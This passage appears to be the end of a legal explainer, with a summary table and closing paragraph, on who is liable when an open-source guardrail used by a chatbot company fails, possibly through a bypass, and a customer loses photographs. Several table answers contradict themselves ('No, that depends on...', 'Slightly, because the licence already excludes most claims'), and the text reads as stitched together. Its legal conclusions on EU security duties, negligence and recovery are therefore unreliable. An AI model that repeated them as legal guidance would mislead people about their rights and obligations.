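| Does the maintainer have a manufacturer's duties? | No, that depends on whether it monetises the guardrail | Clear for hobbyists, unclear for companies that profit indirectly |
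| Must the chatbot app meet the EU's security requirements? | No, but the company has to test the guardrail more carefully | Clear, though courts have not said how much testing is enough |
| Can the customer claim for her photographs? | No | Clear for a coding error, undecided for a bypass |
| Was the company negligent? | Yes, the label is evidence against it | Depends on national law and the facts |
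| Can the company recover its losses from the maintainer? | Slightly, because the licence already excludes most claims | Depends on national law |

The company could have avoided most of this risk by using the guardrail as the maintainer intended. Its engineers could have tested it on invented emails in accounts that held no money and reported the crash to the maintainer.
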